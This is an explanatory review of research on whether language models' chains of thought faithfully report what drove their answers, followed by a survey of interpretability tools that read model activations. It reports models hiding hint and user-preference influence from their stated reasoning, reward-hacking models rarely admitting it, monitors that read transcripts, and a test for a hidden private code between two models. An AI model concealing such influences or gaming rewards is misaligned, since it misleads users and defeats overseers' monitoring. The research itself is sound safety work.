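These figures are higher than 25% and 39%, but the difference isn't reliable evidence of rapid progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it in the meantime.

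Comparing older and newer models within one test is safer. The rates rose in the two families where Young tested both, from 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Size explained little of the variation between models. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that chains of thought seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

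The rate also depends on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young put the same 10,276 cases through three classifiers. A keyword search counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the answer actually depended on the hint, counted 69.7%. The rates for each type of hint in *Lie to Me* differ much more:

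| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords plus panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in a data tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate in one column and the second lowest in the other. A chain of thought might contain a mention of the professor's view, a promise to check it and then a chemical argument for C. The text would include the keyword, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the professor's view decided the answer.

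Many users read only the final answer, which for some models almost never mentions the hint. A rough keyword search by Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice of option. In either case, people who read only the final answer miss the acknowledgement.

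In the newest study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling, on questions where a user's known preferences might sway the answer. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives information about the user's political leaning. This information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the leaning. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an AI agent searches someone's inbox.

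Gema and colleagues required the chain of thought not just to mention the cue but to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less common when the preference had to be inferred than when a summary contained it. The difference between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, a fully open model that had the third-highest acknowledgement rate of the 12 in Young's test. A high acknowledgement rate for one kind of cue therefore seems to be a poor predictor of the rate for other kinds.

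A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate how often an answer follows the preference without any stated decision to do so:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision to follow it, the rate of unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so leaving them unstated added little to its rate, whereas GPT-OSS often followed cues and its answers seldom stated this. In all 15 models, unstated influence was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for cues in the user's message. Instructing the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly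 because unstated influence rose for cues in the user's message.

Each preference in this test has two opposite sides, so a model's answer can match the cue by chance. When that happens, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue is accurate. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. Their results can't be used to extend the trend in Young's figures because the two studies use different measures. Both studies tested only open-weight models, so they don't show whether the rates have risen for the closed models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now sell.

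### Deleting and corrupting the chain of thought

Another group of tests leaves the question alone and edits the chain of thought. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four edits that go back to Lanham and colleagues:

- Early answering cuts the text off before it reaches the answer.
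- Adding a mistake makes one step false and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler replaces the whole text with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part, keeps its meaning and lets the model write the rest.

If an answer depends on the content of the chain of thought, cutting, corrupting or replacing the text should change the answer, but rewording it should not. Suppose Gemma had written that Math.floor gives "0 to 9" before it stated the range of randomNum. A tester could change this to "0 to 5", which would make the range 2 to 7. If Gemma still answered 2 to 9, it wasn't using that step.

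Sun and colleagues score each edit by how far the probability of the original answer falls. When they tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on school science questions, the probability fell by an average of 0.12 for early answering, 0.10 for an added mistake and 0.15 for filler. The original answer therefore kept most of its probability even when the entire chain of thought was removed.

The deleted text may still have been accurate even if the answer stays the same. A model may carry out internally the same steps that it writes down, and if either is enough to produce the answer, deleting the text changes nothing, as with the two positive words in the film review. A changed answer is also ambiguous. A question followed by a row of dots is unlike almost anything in a model's training, so the answer may have changed only because the edit put the model in an unusual state. And when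 an answer does depend on the text, the text may still leave out what prompted it. A chain of thought full of chemical arguments for C can be essential to the answer even though the professor's opinion led the model to look for those arguments.

In 2025, Tutek and colleagues introduced a test that edits the model instead, retraining it to forget the knowledge used in one step of the chain of thought and then checking whether its answer changes. This gets closer to the model's internal workings, but it can test only knowledge that the chain of thought states. Sun and colleagues add that the test is poorly suited to code and mathematics, because the numbers and operators in one step also occur in many unrelated problems, and suppressing them could make the model worse at those problems too.

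### Whether the measures agree

Sun and colleagues asked whether these tests measure the same thing. If they do, training a model to score better on one test should also improve its scores on the others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, picked the most and least faithful according to one test, and trained the model towards the better one. They used three small models, two training methods and two question sets, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic). They also included a measure that compares the input words' Shapley values for the answer with those for the chain of thought.

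| Training target | Scores checked | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four text edits | The other text edits, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four text edits | The other text edits, logic questions | 51 of 72 |
| One of the four text edits | Forgetting a step | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting a step | Text edits and Shapley comparison, science questions | 24 of 30 |
| Forgetting a step | Text edits and Shapley comparison, logic questions | 23 of 25 |

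If the tests had nothing in common, we might expect about half of the cases to improve by chance. The text-editing tests do better than that, but a gain on one still fails to carry over to another in roughly a third of cases. The added-mistake and paraphrasing tests seem to conflict. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react more strongly to added mistakes, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest that models score well on the added-mistake test by reacting to changes in the text, and on the paraphrasing test by staying the same when only the wording changes.

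The table counts how often scores rose, even slightly, and the average gains that carried over from one text edit to another were only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement between two tests also doesn't show that either is right. Sun and colleagues note that there is no gold standard, because nobody knows a model's true reasoning, and they don't claim to validate any of the tests.

They left out planted hints because those results depend so much on how the judge identifies an acknowledgement. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared planted hints directly with two of the other tests, filler and forgetting. They used three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a data tag, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In every combination, at least 80% of the switched answers came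 with a chain of thought that never acknowledged the hint. The researchers then ran both tests on these apparently unfaithful chains of thought.

Many of them passed. In the filler test, the answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for as many as 60% with Llama-3.2-3B and the black squares. Forgetting a single step changed the answer for at least half of that model's texts wherever Zaman and Srivastava could apply the test. Gemma-3-4B's texts passed the filler test more often and the forgetting test less often. Part of the disagreement between the tests is only apparent. The hint test checks whether the text reports a particular influence, while the other two check whether the answer depends on the text or on the knowledge in it, so a chain of thought can fail the hint test and pass the others without contradiction.

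### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava use these results to defend chains of thought. A model's calculation is spread over many layers and a huge number of values, and any readable account has to leave most of it out. They argue that an account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, so the omission doesn't prove that the chain of thought is unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

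To test this, they sampled 128 responses to each question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the hint. If n responses switched and c of them acknowledged it, the estimate for one question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, the average for Gemma-3-4B was close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5. With the data tag and the black squares, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat results as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

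The figure of 0.9 is possible even if each response rarely acknowledges the hint. If each of the 16 responses had the same independent chance of acknowledging it, a chance of only 13% would be enough, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. At that rate, a person who reads a single response would usually miss the hint. The experiment does show that these models can acknowledge the hint, and that a user who suspects a hidden influence may learn something by running the same prompt several times.

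An incomplete account can still be informative. Gema and colleagues tested this with a monitor, a second model that reads a transcript and scores how far the answer was tailored to the user. They measured how often the monitor scores a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the chain of thought and the answer, GPT-5.6-Luna reached 0.71 to 0.73 as the monitor. The chain of thought contributed at most 0.019 of this, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained between 0.020 and 0.027 from the chain of thought in every condition. Incomplete accounts therefore do carry information, as the defence claims, but in this test the answer already contained most of what the monitor needed.

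All these hints are also artificial. A sentence about a Stanford professor is far blunter than most influences in a real prompt, and a model might report it more or less often than ordinary ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of planting hints. A tester asks whether A is larger than B and, separately, whether B is larger than A. A model that answers yes to both, with a different line of reasoning each time, can't have reached both answers by comparing A and B correctly. Reasoning models did better in these tests than other models but were not entirely faithful. A contradiction shows that something is wrong with at least one of the accounts, but it doesn't identify what caused the answers.

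### Comparing the account with the computation

A more direct check compares what a model writes about its reasoning with what researchers find in its activations. In Anthropic's best-known case, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 for 36 + 59. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The attribution graph for the answer showed a different method. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results together gave 95.

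A prediction test on ordinary sums would miss this mismatch, because both methods give the right answer. Only mistakes could distinguish the methods, since forgetting to carry the 1 always makes the answer ten too low, whereas a bad estimate could make it too high or too low.

The case shows that a model can give a fluent, conventional account of a calculation it didn't perform, but not how often this happens. Haiku also wrote its account after answering, so the result doesn't apply to a chain of thought that a model writes before answering and then builds on. The comparison also depends on whether the graph shows the right algorithm, which is uncertain because more than one algorithm can match the same internal values, as in the XOR networks.

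Zaman and Srivastava searched the model's activations for evidence about hints that the chain of thought left out. They converted activations from different layers into the words those activations most favoured, and traced how concepts related to the hint moved through the model when the chain of thought didn't contain them. They also used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, to split the hint's effect on the answer into the part that passed through the chain of thought and the part that bypassed it. Part of the effect passed through chains of thought that never acknowledged the hint.

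This is evidence that such texts sometimes contribute to the model's decision rather than being added afterward. In the professor example, the hint changes which arguments the model writes, and those arguments then help to produce the answer C. The explanation describes the later steps accurately but omits the hint's influence. That may be enough for a reader who wants to check the chemistry, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered C without the hint.

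### Training models to give faithful accounts

Ordinary training does not seem to solve the problem. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that rewarding a model for correct answers improved its acknowledgement rate only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models directly for faithful chains of thought, using counterfactual simulatability as the reward. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts the first model's answer to a different input, which in the hint setting is the same question without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence, up to ten times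 or until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely. The reward discourages omitting a hint's influence or claiming an influence the hint didn't have, but it doesn't discourage following hints.

The main models were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, with questions on general knowledge, logical entailment, ethics and law. Hase and Potts score the hint setting with the geometric mean of two rates:

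score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 0, because the simulator would mark every uninfluenced answer as influenced. The main gain from training was 35 points, and for gpt-oss-120b the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On the entailment questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the trained model judges a story about someone who ate her husband's last donut. It gives reasons for condemning her, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's more lenient opinion.

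In the more general setting, the different input is a related question, such as one that swaps "most" for "least" or asks about another mixture. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points in this setting, and not all of that came from better explanations. Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that saw the model's answer but not its chain of thought. The advantage of reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the entailment questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. On the other ethics set and the law questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without an explanation. The general knowledge questions showed no gain.

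One reason for the difference is probably that a planted hint gives the model a single fact to report, which it can do with the same kind of sentence every time. The answer to a related question can depend on anything the model knows about the topic, and no standard sentence covers that. The gains also barely extended to hints that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an answer as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these hints and from 34% to 72% on ordinary ones. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and found no transfer between them.

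Asking models to be faithful worked less well than training them to be. Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B a definition of faithfulness, told it to be exhaustive, or described the test it was about to take. Describing the test was effective, but training still beat the best prompt by 25 points. Larger models were no more faithful before training. The 4-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both scored about 35% on hints held back from training, and training raised their scores to 61% and 70%, respectively.

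Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between 35 and 2 points as a sign that results with planted hints overstate general performance, and they report that training on naturally occurring behaviours generalises further. Training on planted hints also makes them a weaker test, because a high acknowledgement rate may then reflect practice with that kind of hint. In the randomNum case, the cause was a pair of parameter names that nobody had planted. A model could learn to report every professor in its prompts and still never mention those parameter names.

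## Experiments on tools that read a model's internal activity

Tools that read activations do not depend on what a model writes about itself. If the names max and min affect Gemma's answer, their influence must pass through its activations, even if the answer doesn't mention the names. But nobody can read the raw activation numbers, so every tool has to simplify them. Experiments on these tools test how much information the simplification loses and whether what remains affected the answer.

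### Present in the model or used by it

The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model will probably continue with "Paris". To choose that word, it multiplies its last activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens does the same multiplication early, on an activation h from a middle layer:

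lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the activation as the model does before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the lists might contain meaningless fragments in the early layers, "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" near the end.

The lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the format changes between layers, so the lens often gives unreadable results in the early ones. An unreadable result therefore doesn't mean that a layer contains nothing of interest.

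A clear list can also mislead, because it would look the same whether "France" was a step on the way to "Paris" or a by-product that no later layer uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which needs two similar prompts with different answers. The Eiffel Tower prompt could be paired with "The Colosseum is in the city of", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and replace one activation, such as the one at the end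 of the landmark's name in layer 10, with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the model was using something in that activation to choose the city.

The size of the effect comes from the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", measured in logits:

effect = (lead on the Eiffel Tower prompt − lead after the patch) ÷ (lead on the Eiffel Tower prompt − lead on the Colosseum prompt)

If "Paris" leads by 4 on the first prompt and trails by 4 on the second, a patch that turns the lead into a deficit of 2 has an effect of 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The two versions of the randomNum script would make a good pair for this test, which could show the layer where the parameter names begin to matter.

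A patch copies everything that differs between the two activations. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in country, age and building material, so a large effect shows where the model holds the relevant information but not which of these differences matters. The test also misses anything that works the same way for both prompts, such as whatever part of the model detects that a city should follow "in the city of". If two places in the model each hold enough information about the landmark, patching either one alone may change nothing, just as deleting "superb" from the film review changed nothing.

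As with exact Shapley values, there are too many combinations of parts to test them all. Draye and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of patching parts one at a time, ranking them by effect, and keeping the top ones until they account for 90% of the model's preference. Experimenters switch off the remaining parts by setting them either to zero or to their average value, and the choice affects how large the circuit appears. Draye and colleagues tried both and reported the smaller circuit.

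### What a sparse autoencoder loses

A sparse autoencoder addresses the question that patching leaves open, which is what an activation contains. It rewrites the activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Each z is the feature's coefficient, which measures how strongly the feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. The dictionary has m features, usually many more than the activation has numbers, but almost all the coefficients are zero for any one activation.

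Training has to balance accuracy against brevity. In the original form, it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising λ produces shorter lists of features and less accurate copies. A newer form, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit: it gives every feature a score and keeps only the k highest.

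In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) measured how much of the variance in a model's activations several public autoencoders fail to reproduce. Those for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token and miss 10% to 17% of the variance. For the larger Pythia-160M, autoencoders that keep 32 features miss 6% to 7%. These averages don't show whether the missing part matters to the model. If it contains the influence of max and min, a reader could not find that influence in the feature list.

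The size of the dictionary also affects what the features mean. A small dictionary might have one feature for famous landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, while a larger one might have a feature for each. Leask and colleagues examined this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so they captured information it had missed. But the larger dictionaries' features weren't basic units either. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A list of features is therefore one way of dividing up an activation, and a different dictionary size would give a different list.

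Barez and colleagues list several more failures. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. In another failure, called absorption, a specific feature is active in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for European capitals might be inactive at the word "Paris" because a feature for Paris is active instead. Someone who searched for the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Paris as a capital.

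### Whether the labels are right

A person or a language model usually labels a feature by reading the passages where the feature is most active and describing what those passages have in common. Birardi and Paulo (2026) show in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* how a small set of passages can suggest the wrong label. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature was most active at the word "is", so it looked like a detector for that verb. On five further prompts, its activity also peaked at "the" and "as". The only thing these words had in common was that they came just before "capital". The feature seems to prepare the model to write "capital" rather than detect "is".

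Researchers often grade labels automatically by checking how well another language model can use a label to predict where the feature is active. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders can get similar grades whether they are trained on a real language model or on one whose parameters are random. The random model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, which may be enough to produce features that are easy to label. A label can therefore get a good grade by describing a pattern in the text, even if it describes nothing the model has learned.

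Researchers can also judge the features by whether they do a job better than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues used them to detect concepts from activations, and compared them mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples. They made the task hard in ways that should have favoured ready-made concepts, such as providing few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

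This result is a good reason to prefer a probe when someone already knows which concept to look for. It is a weaker argument against using autoencoders for exploration, because researchers can't use a probe to find a concept they haven't thought to test for. Autoencoders are still being developed, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include early work on versions that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

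### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph connects features to show how the model got from the prompt to the answer, which a list of features at one token doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, builds these graphs by replacing some of the model's components. Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. The paper replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to calculate an MLP's output instead of copying an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of several later ones.

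The software runs this replacement model on a single prompt, holding the attention fixed at its values from the original model. Where the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, the software adds the difference as an unlabeled "error node". According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, the software then calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output token's score. It represents each effect as an arrow.

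The full graph is too large to read, so the software prunes it. It estimates how much each feature influences the output through all its paths, then keeps the most influential features until their combined influence reaches a chosen share of the total. If four features carried 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the influence and the threshold was 80%, the graph would keep the first two. Birardi and Paulo report that a real graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features.

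Researchers can check an arrow by switching off the feature at its start and running the model again. This works like patching, except that it changes one feature rather than a whole activation.

### Small changes that rearrange the graph

Karl Li used pairs of autoencoders in neighbouring layers to study how accurately a graph predicts the result of such a check. He found a problem caused by the cut-off in TopK. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two highest scores, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. Switching off a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The third feature then replaces the second, so the second feature's coefficient drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's coefficient will fall from 3 to 2.8.

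Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, switching off one feature changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for about three quarters or more of the total change. Li measured the graph's error on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. For his main pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739. When he applied the predicted changes to all the scores and then selected the top features again, the median error fell to 0.121.

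However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output when Li tested it on sentences where the model had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject. He attributes this to the features that switch on or off, which together imply a larger change than actually occurs in the model. Some of the jumps therefore come from the autoencoder's cut-off rather than the language model, and a graph that follows them closely describes the autoencoder better than the model.

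The scale of the problem depends on the type of autoencoder. Features that appeared or disappeared accounted for only 5% of the change in a public pair of autoencoders with no fixed limit on the number of features. Li's models are also tiny, and his graphs connect two layers, while Anthropic's cover a whole model. But the result is a strong reason to check any important arrow by rerunning the model, which gives the exact answer and was also faster for the numbers of checks Li timed.

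Retraining the autoencoders also changes the graph. When Li transferred a graph from one training run to another and kept only the features that the second run had selected, much of the graph disappeared. The missing part involved features that fell just below the selection cut-off, which is another reason why two teams could draw different diagrams of the same model.

Another limitation is that the software holds attention fixed, so a graph can show that a feature at "Dallas" influenced a feature at "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. Draye and colleagues object that such explanations are hard to follow because dozens of attention components can contribute to a single arrow.

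One approach is to retrain the model so that its circuits are simpler. Researchers continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty for each attention link between tokens, while limiting how much worse the models could become at predicting text. The retrained models kept fewer than 0.5% of their attention links and lost little accuracy, and their circuits for specific tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections. But the original models may not work the same way, so the simpler circuits may not explain their answers.

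### Hours of reading

Even an accurate graph takes time to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and that those circuits captured just a fraction of the model's computation. Birardi and Paulo give a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Anthropic's researchers also reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. At two hours per prompt, each satisfying explanation would take about eight hours if unsuccessful graphs take as long to read as successful ones.

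An attribution graph also covers very little text, because it traces the score of a single output token. A graph of Gemma's mistake could explain why the model wrote "9" but not the rest of the sentence. At two hours per graph, reading one for every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work.

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that simpler circuits don't remove this labour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced almost all their parameters to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each part of such a model has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text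 has 12 parts and 9 connections.

The researchers still spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. That time included removing parts that had no real function and checking each description by patching, so it produced a much better-tested explanation than a few hours with an attribution graph would.

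That extra work let Gao and colleagues make a testable prediction. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is about the strongest support an explanation of a circuit can have, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict an error nobody had seen. But models of this kind are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

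Birardi and Paulo tried to reduce the labour for ordinary models by grouping the features of a graph automatically. Their software tests each feature on four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, records where its activation peaks, and uses fixed rules to assign it a role, such as detecting "Texas" or preparing the model to write "Austin". Features with the same role and name form a group. The table compares the result for the Dallas prompt with a version that people labelled by hand.

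| | Labelled by people | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 |
| Named groups | 5 | 8 |
| Share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through the groups | 30% | 53% |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

The last row shows the results of a test of whether the groups affect the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo ran a version of the prompt for each of the other 49 states, suppressing that state's groups and boosting those for Texas, to see whether the answer changed to Austin. The hand-labelled version supplied only the Texas groups in this test, because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs. Random sets of features never changed the answer to Austin, and sets of highly influential features did so for at most 6 states. The groups therefore capture something that the model uses.

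However, the test is generous, because the software tried several combinations of groups for each pair of states and searched for a boost strong enough to work. A success therefore shows that the groups can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them to the same degree. Results also varied by subject, with swaps working for 78% of pairs in prompts about books and their characters but only 19% in prompts about painters. The method also leaves almost half of the influence in the Dallas graph outside any group.

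### Training a model to read activations

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", so an expert has to interpret their output. Activation-to-text decoders are meant to remove that need by producing ordinary sentences. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe it without being asked a question.

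Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to take an activation as part of their prompt. In one type of training example, the target model receives a known instruction, such as to discuss quantum mechanics. The researchers insert one of its activations into the oracle's prompt, ask what the assistant is going to talk about, and train the oracle to give the right answer. The standard training also has the oracle answer yes-or-no classification questions and predict the words just before or after the activation.

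One test used a model that had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it gives clues to a secret word but must never say it. The oracle, which had not been trained on this game, identified the secret word, "tree", from the Taboo model's activations.

Other tests are harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the problem of text inversion. An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct the text around it, so an oracle could rebuild that text and answer as any reader would. For example, an oracle that recovered the names max and min from Gemma's activations might explain that the model had assumed an exclusive upper limit. But it could have guessed this from general programming knowledge, so its answer would be no better evidence than a programmer's guess. The Taboo test partly avoids this problem because the text contains clues to the secret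 word but not the word itself.

The paper's suggested improvements include better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens at once, but these don't remove the effect of the question itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names. Their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

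### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A natural-language autoencoder needs no questions and no known answers. It consists of two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards both for reducing the error:

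error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This calculation does not require the description to be readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries and the reconstructor to turn them into activations, which raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further gains came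 from reinforcement learning. The descriptions therefore start as one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Another risk was that the two models would develop a private code, hiding information in ordinary-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning a human reader would see.

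The descriptions of the model's internal activity are often partly false. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description included a claim that the text cited a particular chronicle, which it never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

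The training objective helps to explain these invented details. It rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the original activation, and a false detail about the right subject can help with that. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true one damaged the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim about the right subject did more damage than removing an unrelated one. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and it will state them as fluently as everything else.

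Readers can check this tool's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such reference for its claims about the model's plans or beliefs, which are the claims people most want from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to trust claims more if they recur at several tokens, but they established these rules only for claims about the text.

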